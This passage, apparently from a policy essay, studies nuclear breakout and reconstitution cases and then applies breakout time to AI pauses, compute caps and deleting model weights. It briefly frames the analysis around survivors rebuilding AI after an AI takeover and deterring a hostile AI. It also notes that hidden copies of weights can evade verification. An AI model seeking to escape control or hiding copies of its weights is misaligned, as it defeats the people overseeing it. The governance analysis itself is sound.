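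North Korean workers began the job that autumn under American supervision. They removed furnaces and lathes from the fuel plant, cut pipes at the reactor and took out the machinery that moved used fuel into the reprocessing plant. They also began unloading the reactor's 8,000 fuel rods. Hecker estimated how long North Korea would need to undo the work.

| Task | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Restore the reprocessing plant | A few months |
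| Rebuild the inside of the reactor's cooling tower | One year according to its chief engineer, probably much less according to Hecker |
| Adapt stored fuel made for a larger reactor | Close to one year |
| Restart everything, as of February 2008 | 6 to 12 months |
| Restart everything after completing all the steps | 12 to 18 months |

The tasks overlap, so the total time is less than the sum of their times. Hecker also noticed that North Korea was storing all the equipment it removed, which he took as a hedge in case the agreement failed. But the rules banned maintenance, and Yongbyon officials told him they would eventually lose the ability to restart. If the agreement had lasted, the lack of maintenance might have delayed a restart more than removing the equipment did.

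North Korea stopped disabling its nuclear plants in August 2008 during a dispute over verification. *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant* (Crail, 2008) reports that it had completed 8 of 11 steps by the American count, and had unloaded 4,740 fuel rods. Hecker told Crail that the reprocessing plant could run again "a month or so" after workers put the equipment back. The disabling resumed for a time, but in April 2009 North Korea left the talks and announced that it would reverse the work, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). It tested its second bomb that May, and by November it said it had finished reprocessing the fuel rods.

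The reactor did not run again until 2013, but North Korea only announced that April that it would restart it, and satellite images showed steam coming from the site in August. The long shutdown therefore doesn't show that Hecker's estimate was too short. The loss of the cooling tower, which North Korea had blown up in June 2008 as a gesture of good faith, may have slowed the work a little. In the meantime North Korea had found another way to make bomb material, by enriching uranium. Its officials told Hecker in February 2008 that they had no enrichment programme, but in November 2010 they showed him a new plant at Yongbyon that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. The negotiators had carefully measured how long the plutonium plants would take to restart, while North Korea had probably been working on a sneak-out with uranium.

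### South Africa, Libya and Syria

South Africa had six finished bombs when President F.W. de Klerk ordered them destroyed in early 1990. Soviet and Cuban forces no longer seemed to threaten the country, and the white minority government was preparing to give up power. Technicians melted down the uranium cores, broke up the equipment and destroyed most of the weapons documents. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and de Klerk told the public about the bombs in March 1993.

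South Africa kept about 220 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs, under IAEA inspection. Many of the people who had built the weapons also stayed in the country. A later government that wanted to rebuild them in the 1990s would have needed new workshops and drawings, but it would already have had bomb material and experienced staff. No South African government has tried to rebuild the weapons.

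Libya was much further from a bomb when it gave up its programme in December 2003. It had bought centrifuge parts and weapon designs from A.Q. Khan's smuggling network, but had assembled only a few small sets of centrifuges. In January 2004 an American aircraft flew out about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment, and a ship later collected most of the rest. Libyan officials told the IAEA that nobody in the country had been competent to evaluate the weapon designs. Libya would have needed years to train people, so its lack of expertise probably held it back more than the loss of anything the Americans took away.

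Rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 with the help of NATO air strikes, years after he had agreed to give up Libya's nuclear programme. North Korea has since cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons. Gaddafi might have wanted to rebuild the programme in his final months in power, but he lacked the equipment and time to do so.

Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert on 6 September 2007. American officials said it was a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and similar to the one at Yongbyon. Syria denied this and quickly cleared the site. Hecker thought the speed of the clean-up made it more likely the building had been nuclear, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor.

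There is no confirmed evidence that Syria tried to replace its destroyed reactor. Syria had less money and fewer nuclear specialists than Iraq had after Osirak, and its supplier was being watched closely. The case fits Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis that states with little nuclear industry may not rebuild. But it is weak evidence, because civil war broke out in 2011 and the government soon lost control of the area around the site, so nobody knows what Syria would have done in peacetime.

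### Skill that documents do not carry

In a 1995 paper, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that people could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. They challenged the common view that disarmament can never be permanent because the knowledge will always exist. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot fully put into words. Most cyclists, for example, could not explain how they keep their balance.

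MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing and building a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as physics, and that this knowledge exists only in people, so it disappears if they retire or die without training successors. Later builders would still have the textbooks and perhaps the blueprints, but they would have to recover the skills by trial and error. MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason to expect this to be easier than learning them the first time.

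Part of their evidence comes from Los Alamos, where the physicists had expected the design work to be simple. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, thought in 1942 that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. An early plan for the laboratory was for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen.

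The programmes that followed are a better test, because they started with some of what Los Alamos had learned.

| Country | Start of programme | First test | Knowledge from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed description of an American bomb, supplied by a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | More than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
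| France | 1955 | 1960 | Some scientists who had worked on American bomb material, but not on weapons |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training and plant designs, but little on weapons |

All four later programmes took longer than the original American one. The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy an American bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people, and officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and later said his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. In 1944 Britain planned an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 it had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of those staff worked on weapons. Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested design from China and still took several years to make it work.

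The dates in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because each country had to produce its own fissile material and design a weapon. The Soviet Union also had to build its plutonium industry in a country devastated by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that nobody can tell how long the design work would have taken if the material had been available from the start. The amount of work the Soviet and British teams had to repeat is stronger evidence, because good documents should have spared them much of it.

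MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that computer models could not replace judgement, which they had learned from experienced colleagues and from seeing their predictions succeed or fail in tests. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to stress skills that only testing could maintain. But neither the laboratory staff who supported a ban nor the computer specialists denied that these skills mattered.

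As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi knew, every country's first test had worked. This counts against a strong version of the argument, because it is surprising if bomb-making depends heavily on skills that each country has to learn for itself. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was at best a partial success in Hecker's view, but that was 11 years after their paper.

Mackenzie and Spinardi accept other limits to their argument too. Anyone rebuilding nuclear weapons would know that the task was possible, which the Manhattan Project's scientists did not. They could learn some of the skills in civilian nuclear power or conventional weapons work, and they might settle for a crude device. South Africa's small programme took some short cuts of this kind, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article in which Mackenzie and Spinardi summarise their paper. Theodore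 Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, once argued that a small group with stolen material could build a crude bomb without much specialised skill, although he later put his name to a more cautious assessment.

They therefore claim only that having to relearn would slow a country down, perhaps enough for intelligence agencies to notice before it finished. They also want tighter control of fissile material and changes that make governments less interested in having the bomb. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the idea from weapons to the whole system behind them, including the institutions that run it and the meaning people attach to it.

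Survivors of an AI takeover would face a similar delay if building AI also relies on tacit skill.

### A bomb on paper and a lost material

Two American cases seem to conflict. Three inexperienced physicists designed a bomb without access to any secrets, but the world's oldest nuclear weapons industry struggled to make something it had made before.

The Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment in the spring of 1964 to find out whether a small country could design a nuclear weapon from published information. The laboratory chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn (National Security Archive, 2025). Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use Livermore's computers and ask its staff to run experiments, but only with techniques from the open literature. They communicated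 with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no one could give them hints, even by raising an eyebrow.

The laboratory expected the experiment to last a year. It took about three, although the physicists worked part-time and spent three person-years in total. They finished their draft report in December 1966 and submitted the design for a hypothetical test in April 1967. Dobson and Selden learned only after their final briefing that the bomb would probably have exploded with a force similar to that of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (Wellerstein, 2012), the report caused a stir when the government declassified it in 2003, because an official study had found decades earlier that essentially no secrets were left in designing a nuclear weapon.

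The experiment is strong evidence that good physicists can recreate a basic design from public sources. It didn't test whether they could build one, because the rules excluded engineering and fabrication problems. The report assumed that the country would also have a weapons factory and a reactor with supporting plants, which would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, put the physicists in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. They also relied on experienced designers to tell them how well the bomb would work. A country without such designers would probably have wanted a test explosion.

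Fogbank is the code name of a secret material used in the W76, an American submarine-launched warhead. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes how the government nearly lost the ability to make it. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee produced Fogbank in the 1980s and kept few records. Production stopped in the 1990s, and Y-12 dismantled all its Fogbank facilities except a small pilot plant. By 2000, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) needed more to refurbish the warheads, almost everyone who knew how to make it had left.

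The NNSA planned to build a new plant by March 2005 and allowed two years to relearn the process. The plant opened about a year late, and in March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, so the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on solving the production problems, $23 million on developing a substitute, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay.

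The NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe. In a statement that appears in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the usual difficulties of starting a complicated new plant, made worse by retirements. The Center argued that bad management had caused at least as much trouble as the lack of trained staff. The dates give this some support, since the new plant's late opening almost exactly matches the delay to the warhead.

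The plant opened in about spring 2006, and the NNSA said it had been making good Fogbank since spring 2008. Relearning the process therefore took about two years, as planned, even with a pilot plant and ample money. Better records might not have saved all of that time. Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* reported in 2009 that the original process had depended on an impurity whose importance the first makers had not understood, so they could not have written it down.

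The two cases are compatible because the physicists had to produce a design, which they could do from published knowledge, while Y-12 had to manufacture a material, which took practice. The NNSA also needed the new Fogbank to perform like the original in a sophisticated warhead. Survivors who needed only a crude device, or an AI far weaker than the best, might not have to meet such a strict standard.

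### Material, equipment, people, documents and intent

The table compares what each programme still had after its halt or loss. The last column gives a judgement of which missing element probably delayed each programme's return most.

| Programme | Material | Equipment | People | Documents | Intent | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea after 1994 | Kept in used fuel | Mostly kept | Kept | Kept | Kept as an option | Equipment, at the neglected fuel plant and the unfinished reactors |
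| North Korea after 2007 | Kept | Removed but stored | Kept | Kept | Strong | Intent to restart the reactor, while it pursued enrichment |
| Iraq after 1991 | Only unenriched or low-enriched uranium | Destroyed | Mostly kept | Mostly surrendered, some hidden | Postponed | Equipment, which sanctions and inspections kept it from replacing |
| Iran after June 2025 | Probably survives, hard to reach | Large plants destroyed | Mostly kept | Probably kept | Unknown | Equipment, or a decision to wait |
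| South Africa after 1991 | Kept | Weapons equipment destroyed | Dispersed | Mostly destroyed | None | Intent |
| Libya after 2003 | Very little | Removed | Few specialists | Removed | None apparent | Intent, then a lack of people if it had tried |
| Syria after 2007 | No known bomb material | Reactor destroyed | Probably few | Unknown | Unknown | Equipment, then civil war |
| American Fogbank production | Ingredients available | Mostly dismantled | Almost all gone | Few | Strong | Equipment and people together |

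Lost equipment caused delays most often, partly because bombs and inspectors can destroy equipment more easily than knowledge. Equipment losses are also the easiest for outsiders to see. A lack of skilled people may have caused delays that nobody recorded, particularly in Libya and Syria. Documents made the least visible difference. Libya had weapon designs it could not evaluate, and the Nth Country physicists designed a bomb without any secret documents.

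Eight cases are too few to rank the five factors with confidence, and two of them come from the same country. The programmes that stayed shut are especially hard to interpret, because governments that did not rebuild often did not want to. South Africa's leaders had no use for a bomb, so their long abstention is almost no evidence of how long a determined government there would have needed to build one. Survivors trying to rebuild AI would presumably be determined, so the Soviet bomb and Fogbank may be better guides to how long relearning takes. But governments funded the Soviet and American teams, and nobody was trying to destroy their laboratories.

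## Virtual arsenals and deterrence by the ability to rebuild

Inspectors in Iraq, Iran and North Korea treated a state's ability to rebuild as a danger, but some advocates of disarmament have wanted to use it as a deterrent. They propose that nuclear powers give up their assembled weapons while keeping the ability to remake them. A state that cheated would then gain nothing, because its rivals would soon rearm.

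*Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010) traces the idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, in which American officials proposed that an international authority run the world's dangerous nuclear plants. The authority could not have defended a plant against its host country, so the officials wanted to spread the plants among the major powers. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others could then seize theirs.

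Jonathan Schell, an American writer who campaigned for disarmament, developed the idea in *The Abolition* (1984). Earlier plans for abolishing nuclear weapons seemed to need a world government to enforce them, and hardly anyone wanted one. Schell thought states could manage without one because people would always know how to make the weapons. A state that secretly built an arsenal would provoke the others to build theirs, which would restore the balance of terror. In Schell's system, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". A treaty would set how ready each state could be to rearm. Leaders would only have to look further ahead, like chess players who stop the game four moves before checkmate instead of two. With no finished weapons, nobody could start a nuclear war by accident.

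In 1997 the defence analyst Michael Mazarr edited a book on what he called virtual nuclear arsenals. Under his proposal, states would take the warheads off their missiles and partly dismantle their forces, but keep the parts so they could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks.

Ford uses the term "countervailing reconstitution" for deliberately keeping the capacity to produce nuclear weapons in case someone else starts, as distinct from the latency that countries acquire as a by-product of civilian nuclear power. In 2007, as an American official, he said publicly that the idea deserved study. The United States was already using a mild form of it. From the 1990s it cut its deployed weapons but kept spare warheads in reserve, and the Bush and Obama administrations planned to replace some of the spares with factories that could make new warheads. This shows that the ability to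 rebuild can replace some weapons, but the United States still had thousands of others.

### Why cheating is supposed to gain nothing

The case for complete disarmament with virtual arsenals rests on three premises:

1. If a state began to rebuild nuclear weapons, the others would notice.
2. They could rebuild their own before the cheat gained anything lasting.
3. States want nuclear weapons mainly for an advantage over rivals who have none, or to answer rivals who have them.

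If all three hold, a state has no reason to cheat. Critics have attacked each of them.

The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that anyone would notice a government hiding plutonium in a disarmed world. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he pointed out that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and that water would hide its radiation at the bottom of a well. Only the fear of a whistle-blower would make hiding it risky, and he expected even responsible governments to keep some in case others did. The strategist Herman Kahn had argued in 1960 that such cheating matters more after disarmament, because a few hidden bombs would hardly affect a balance between two large arsenals but could be decisive against countries with none. Inspectors would therefore have to be far more thorough in a disarmed world than they are now.

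Detecting a violation would also be useless unless leaders acted on it. David Kay, who later led the Iraq Survey Group, observed that governments sometimes avoid finding violations because they would then have to respond. His example was the Allied inspectors who ignored German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles. Peter Wilson, who had worked on virtual arsenals at the RAND Corporation, wondered whether an American president would restart weapons production knowing that countries around the world would follow.

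The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz thought rebuilding would come too late. He argued that one state's weapons factories could not deter another state from making weapons, because only weapons deter. He gave the Cold War example of a "Hamburg grab", in which an aggressor quickly seizes a city. By the time the victim had rebuilt its arsenal, it could recover the city only by threatening nuclear war, and the aggressor might not believe it would start one over a single city.

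Schelling's main worry was a major war, or a crisis that looked likely to become one. Every government would have to assume that the others were about to rebuild, so all would start. The first to finish could use its weapons on its rivals' factories, or demand that they either surrender or let its teams find and destroy their nuclear sites. Ford compares this to 1914, when Germany's war plan depended on winning its first battles before Russia finished mobilising.

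Mazarr replied that states were highly unlikely to adopt plans to fire their weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford is not reassured, because a peacetime doctrine might not restrain a government that saw a brief chance to disarm its enemy. Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, attributes Schelling's objection to a belief that nuclear weapons would be irresistible in a major crisis. There is some reason to doubt this, since Schelling himself counts eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them. But few of those nuclear powers had reason to think their opponent might have a bomb within weeks, and that possibility is what would make waiting so dangerous in a rebuilding race.

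Ford says the premise about why states want nuclear weapons has had the least attention, and it may be the weakest. A country that fears a neighbour's much larger army might prefer both countries having nuclear weapons to neither having them. The neighbour's ability to rebuild would not deter that country from rebuilding, because it would already have accepted that the neighbour would rebuild too.

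### A race between two states

Schelling thought the most useful way to answer whether a country has the bomb was to give a schedule of how many weapons it could produce by what date. An example with two such schedules shows when a country would gain from racing to build weapons.

Suppose that states A and B have both disarmed. Each needs some weeks to rebuild a small arsenal, and some weeks to notice that the other has started and decide to follow. If A starts first, it will be the only nuclear power for a period that we can call its lead:

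A's lead = B's detection time + B's rebuilding time − A's rebuilding time

The table gives all times in weeks and assumes that both states detect equally quickly.

| Situation | Detection time | A's rebuilding time | B's rebuilding time | A's lead if A starts first | B's lead if B starts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, quick detection | 2 | 12 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal states, slow detection | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
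| A rebuilds faster | 2 | 6 | 12 | 8 | None (A finishes 4 weeks earlier) |
| Both rebuild very fast | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If we add the formula for A's lead to the matching one for B's, the rebuilding times cancel out:

A's lead + B's lead = A's detection time + B's detection time

So unless both states detect cheating instantly, at least one of them can gain a lead by starting first, whatever their rebuilding times. Making those times equal only gives both states the same advantage. Hidden weapons are worse, because if A reveals a few finished bombs it has kept, its lead is B's entire rebuilding time, which is 12 weeks in most of these cases.

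A lead is worth having only if A can use it to stop B from rebuilding. Suppose that success is worth 10 to the attacker and costs the victim 40. If the attack fails, B finishes its weapons and the resulting war costs each side 50. Suppose also that a two-week lead gives A a 70 per cent chance of destroying B's rebuilding sites in time. The expected value of racing is then:

(0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 50) = −8

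In peacetime A can expect zero from doing nothing, so it should not race. In a crisis, however, A also has to consider that B might race. If B does so while A waits, A can expect:

−(0.7 × 40) − (0.3 × 50) = −43

Racing is therefore A's better choice if it thinks the chance that B will otherwise race first is more than 8 in 43, or about 19 per cent. B can make the same calculation, and each state's preparations will make the other more afraid. They could end up in a nuclear war even though both would rather have stayed disarmed.

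Now suppose both states protect their sites so well that the same two-week lead gives only a 20 per cent chance of success. Racing is worth −38, and waiting while the other side races is worth −48. A should now race only if it thinks the chance of B racing is above 79 per cent. The values are invented, but the example shows why almost everyone who has written about virtual arsenals insists that the ability to rebuild must survive an attack.

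### Whether states could protect the ability to rebuild

The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz argue that states could protect their rebuilding sites from attack by spreading them out and burying them deep underground. Iran's experience partly supports this argument, since the tunnels at Isfahan were too deep for the largest American bombs.

However, a state needs more than a few surviving tunnels. To stop a missile on a submarine at sea, an enemy has to find the submarine or shoot down the missile. If the warhead is in pieces in one place, the missile in another and the submarine in port, the enemy can attack any of them or the roads between them. Schelling called this a "perverse kind" of dispersal, because it gives the enemy more ways to disable the weapon. Dispersal helps a state that has several complete sets of everything it needs, but harms one that scatters a single set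 over many places.

Inspection makes the sites harder to protect, because inspectors have to know where they are to check for cheating, and a rival could use the same information to choose its targets. Mazarr acknowledged this dilemma and was not sure anyone could resolve it. People who wanted to convince a hostile AI that they could rebuild would also find it hard to prove this without revealing where they would do it.

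Schell also recommended defences against missiles and aircraft, because a country that cheated would have only a small, untested force and good defences might stop most of it. That would shorten the time its lead was useful. But the cheating country might have defences of its own, and its rivals would then need longer to rebuild arsenals large enough to get past them.

Equal rebuilding times would be very hard to arrange. Russia regularly remanufactures its warheads, so it can probably make far more plutonium cores a year than the United States, which closed its main plant for them at Rocky Flats in 1989. Los Alamos delivered its first replacement core in 2003, but the core didn't pass its quality review until 2007. A treaty would have to even out differences like this in every part of the process, including secret designs and delivery systems. Mazarr worried that dictatorships could also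 decide faster than democracies. Each state would have a reason to design weapons that it could assemble quickly, so an arms race could continue even if no weapons were assembled. States would need regular drills to stay ready, and in a crisis others might mistake a drill for the start of rearmament.

Schelling saw one way out of a race. The rivals might agree to let each other build a minimum arsenal, under the same inspectors who had been checking that they had none. He still preferred the existing calm between the nuclear powers to what he called "a nervous world". Ford accepts most of the objections, but he thinks the spread of nuclear technology may create a world of near-nuclear states whether or not anyone plans it. The critics seem to have the better argument about complete disarmament. The case for keeping factories instead of some spare warheads is much stronger, because the remaining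 weapons would protect a state while it rebuilt.

### How states use latency today

No group of states has tried virtual arsenals, so the evidence comes from countries that could build nuclear weapons but have not, in a world where others already have them. In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, said that whether his country had to start producing an atomic bomb depended "least of all on Yugoslavia", meaning that other countries could prevent it by not attacking. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann (2024) treats this as an attempt to deter attack with weapons Yugoslavia had not built, and describes three ways such a threat can work.

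In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to build nuclear weapons but not necessarily to use them. Egypt's President Nasser said in 1961 that his country would get them at any cost if Israel did. A state can also direct this threat at an ally. In 1973 Spain, which was not yet in NATO, hoped to get more American protection by showing Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, a study concluding that Spain could build a bomb quickly.

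In deterrence by delayed attack, a state threatens to build a bomb after a war starts and use it before the war ends. Schell's proposal depended on this threat, and Fuhrmann thinks it gives China and North Korea a reason to be careful with Japan.

Deterrence by doubt depends on an enemy suspecting that a state already has a bomb. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, wondered whether Saddam Hussein might use a nuclear device on his troops, but the invasion went ahead.

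Fuhrmann names three obstacles to this kind of deterrence. First, the punishment comes late, so an attacker may not think that far ahead, may care less about distant harm, or may expect to win or destroy the plants first. Second, carrying out the threat would also hurt the state making it, because building a bomb can bring sanctions and using one would be far worse. For example, nobody would have believed that Japan would build nuclear weapons just because Russian aircraft briefly entered its airspace in 2006. Third, the threat can provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a country seriously considered attacking another's nuclear plants to stop it from getting the bomb.

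Fuhrmann therefore expects latency to deter only when the state has enrichment or reprocessing plants that its enemies know about, and only when something vital to the state is at stake. Latency also deters better if the state shows restraint, by which he means that its leaders have not committed to building a bomb. Deterrence by proliferation requires restraint, because an enemy that expects the state to build a bomb anyway gains nothing by holding back. But restraint weakens deterrence by doubt, since a state that convinces others of its peaceful intentions also convinces them that it has no bomb.

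### When latency protects and when it provokes

Fuhrmann tested the theory with 20 case studies and statistics on countries that had enrichment or reprocessing plants. In a talk on his book, *Influence Without Arms* (2024), he describes comparing how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations before and after one of them acquired such a plant, using data from 1946 to 2010. The rivals' positions became 8 to 12 per cent more similar over at least the next six years if that state had a restrained programme, but 10 to 32 per cent less similar if it was racing for a bomb. He also found that latent states with restrained programmes had fewer international crises and that their rivals were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. States that were racing deterred crises less reliably and faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

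Voting alike at the United Nations is very different from deciding not to invade, so the results on crises are more relevant to deterrence, but restraint is hard to measure. Fuhrmann classified programmes by what each state was doing, while deterrence depends on what its enemies believed, and he acknowledges that officials in the same government can disagree about that. Restrained states may also be on better terms with their rivals for other reasons, although he used statistical methods to try to allow for such differences. The political scientists Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark also studied this question and concluded that latency by itself "provides few security benefits". Fuhrmann predicts that the benefits will often be small and unreliable. He thinks that only a state within days of a bomb would benefit from latency against an army that could quickly overthrow its government.

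In the spring of 2025 Iran was within days of having the material for a bomb, though not the bomb itself. That April, in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (2025), Fuhrmann judged that Iran had the technology to deter this way but not the reputation. Some American and Israeli officials believed it was determined to build a bomb, so threatening to build one no longer deterred them and instead gave them a reason to attack. He thought Iran might still deter by delayed attack or by doubt if it could convince its enemies that its programme would survive a first strike. Israel attacked two months later. Much of the uranium probably survived, but the prospect of its survival had not been enough to deter Israel or the United States.

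Brewer's *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) examines this failure and finds that Iran became less secure between 2023 and 2025 as its nuclear capability grew. In *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope Between Power and Peril* (2026), Brewer describes how Iranian officials, who had usually played down any interest in nuclear weapons, began in April 2024 to debate openly whether to build them. Some said Iran would do so if attacked. Brewer thinks these threats did Iran more harm than good, which fits Fuhrmann's view that latency works best with restraint.

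Iran's security was getting worse for other reasons too. *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence*, published by the Middle East Institute in Singapore, describes how Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, lost much of its leadership, and how the fall of Syria's government in December 2024 cut an important route for supporting it. Israel could therefore attack Iran at less risk. Iran may have talked more about nuclear weapons partly because it felt weaker.

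Nobody has bombed Japan's plants, but this is weak evidence that latency protects a state, because Japan has an American alliance and few people think it wants a bomb. Iran's case is stronger evidence that latency can fail to protect even a state with a very short breakout time. The Greek think tank ELIAMEP argues in *The Strategy Iran Built for Forty Years* that Iran's closeness to a weapon became the justification for attacking it. The think tank expects Iran to conclude that only a finished bomb would prevent further strikes. Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader, came close to saying this before the second campaign began. According to INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, he told Iranian television in October 2025 that he would support building a bomb if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defence minister.

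## Breakout time applied to AI pauses and attacks on data centres

Governments used Iran's breakout time both to negotiate limits on its nuclear programme and to argue for bombing it. Researchers have proposed using breakout time in similar ways for AI. Some want a treaty that would keep every country years away from dangerous AI, and others have estimated how far attacks on data centres would set a country back. All of them need to know how long it would take to build a dangerous AI from a given starting point.

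### What an AI breakout time has to specify

AI breakout time is how long a particular group would take, after deciding to go ahead, to get a system that reaches a stated danger threshold. An estimate therefore has to specify the group, the chips and models it already has, and the threshold. Nuclear analysts can roughly agree on how much uranium a bomb needs, but AI researchers have no agreed threshold, so two estimates of AI breakout time may measure quite different things.

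*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, uses "breakout time" in two ways. In one passage it means the time someone would need to carry out any prohibited activity, such as making advanced AI chips in secret or building a hidden data centre. In another it means the time a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. A country with plenty of chips but no chip factories might take many years by the first definition and a few months by the second. Both definitions include secret work, which nuclear analysts would call a sneak-out.

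The easiest part to calculate is the training run. If it needs C operations, and the group has N chips that each perform s operations a second and do useful work for a fraction u of the time, then:

training time = C / (N × s × u)

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty also from MIRI, applies this to Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. It assumes that the chip runs at half its top speed for low-precision arithmetic, which is about 10^15 operations a second. The table uses the same assumption for larger groups of chips.

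| H100 chips | 10^23 operations | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |

The biggest training runs of 2025 used about 10^26 operations. A group that already has a good model might need only further training, perhaps 10^23 operations, so starting with a model can matter as much as having a thousand times more chips. A training method that needed only a tenth of the operations would let 10,000 chips finish the largest job in 12 days instead of four months.

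These are minimum times, since they leave out failed runs, experiments, collecting data and connecting the chips. They also don't show when a system becomes dangerous. Separative work is a reliable guide to how close a state is to bomb material, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how large a training run would produce a particularly dangerous AI. They would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can predict those before training, so they limit operations, which they can count.

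### A pause set by breakout time

A proposal from September 2026, published ahead of a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, would apply the approach of the Iran deal to AI. It argues that freezing AI at its present level, banning systems above some level of danger, or capping the number of chips anyone may hold could each leave a cheat too close to dangerous AI. It would instead permit only AI so limited that a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach the danger threshold. It sets that threshold at AI that can improve itself without human help or enable biological attacks on people, for example by helping someone create and release a new virus.

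AI models already help researchers build their successors, so the last fifth of the way to dangerous AI should take less time than the fifth before it. A model that is harmless in itself could therefore be unsafe to permit. The last step in enriching uranium to bomb material, from 60 per cent, is also very quick, so the proposal overstates the difference between uranium and AI when it assumes that every pound of uranium takes the same work. The difference is that enriched uranium doesn't make centrifuges work faster, while a capable model can speed up all the research that follows.

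The target is longer than the one year that negotiators wanted for Iran because the estimate is much less certain. The aim is to have at least one year in practice, which the proposal describes as somewhat arbitrary but long enough for slow institutions to react. If the estimate were three times too long, a three-year target would still leave governments a year to respond, while a one-year target would leave four months, which might be too short.

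The proposal's estimate is that self-improving AI was one to two years away at the September 2026 pace of progress. According to the proposal, freezing existing models would therefore leave too little time, and some would have to be destroyed. It suggests deleting the weights of at least GPT-6, Mythos and Fable 5.1, which were then among the most capable models of OpenAI and Anthropic, but describes this choice as a gut instinct. Their loss would also slow other companies, because many train cheaper models on the answers of leading ones, a method called distillation.

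However, deletion can't push anyone back further than the best open-weight models, which the proposal puts six to eight months behind the leaders. At the old pace of progress, that would lengthen a breakout time of one to two years to between 18 and 32 months. If the shorter estimates were right, limits on chips and research would have to provide the rest of the breakout time. The proposal treats chips and models as partial substitutes, so a pause could permit a stronger model, or a weaker model and twice as many chips, with the same breakout time. The authority running the pause could delete the best permitted model if someone leaked a better training method, or cut the number of chips anyone could hold if someone released an open-weight model above the limit. The United States and China would have to keep agreeing on such changes, using estimates that neither could test.

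The Iran deal is mixed evidence that this could work. It worked while both sides kept to it, and according to the proposal, it collapsed because of politics rather than the breakout target. China would probably also be an easier partner than Iran, according to the proposal, because American relations with Iran have been much worse. But the governments that negotiated Iran's limits were far stronger than Iran and could threaten it with sanctions and air strikes. The United States and China would find it much harder to force each other to comply.

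Barnett and Scher had already written in May 2025 that if AI could automate AI research, breakout times "may be very short, even given limited compute", and countries might have to delete such systems and return to weaker ones. They thought it would be difficult to verify that a country had done so. Inspectors could watch a company wipe its servers and still miss a copy on a few disks elsewhere. If the deleted model was close to the danger threshold, whoever kept the copy would have a much shorter breakout time than everyone else believed.

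### Breakout provisions in a draft treaty

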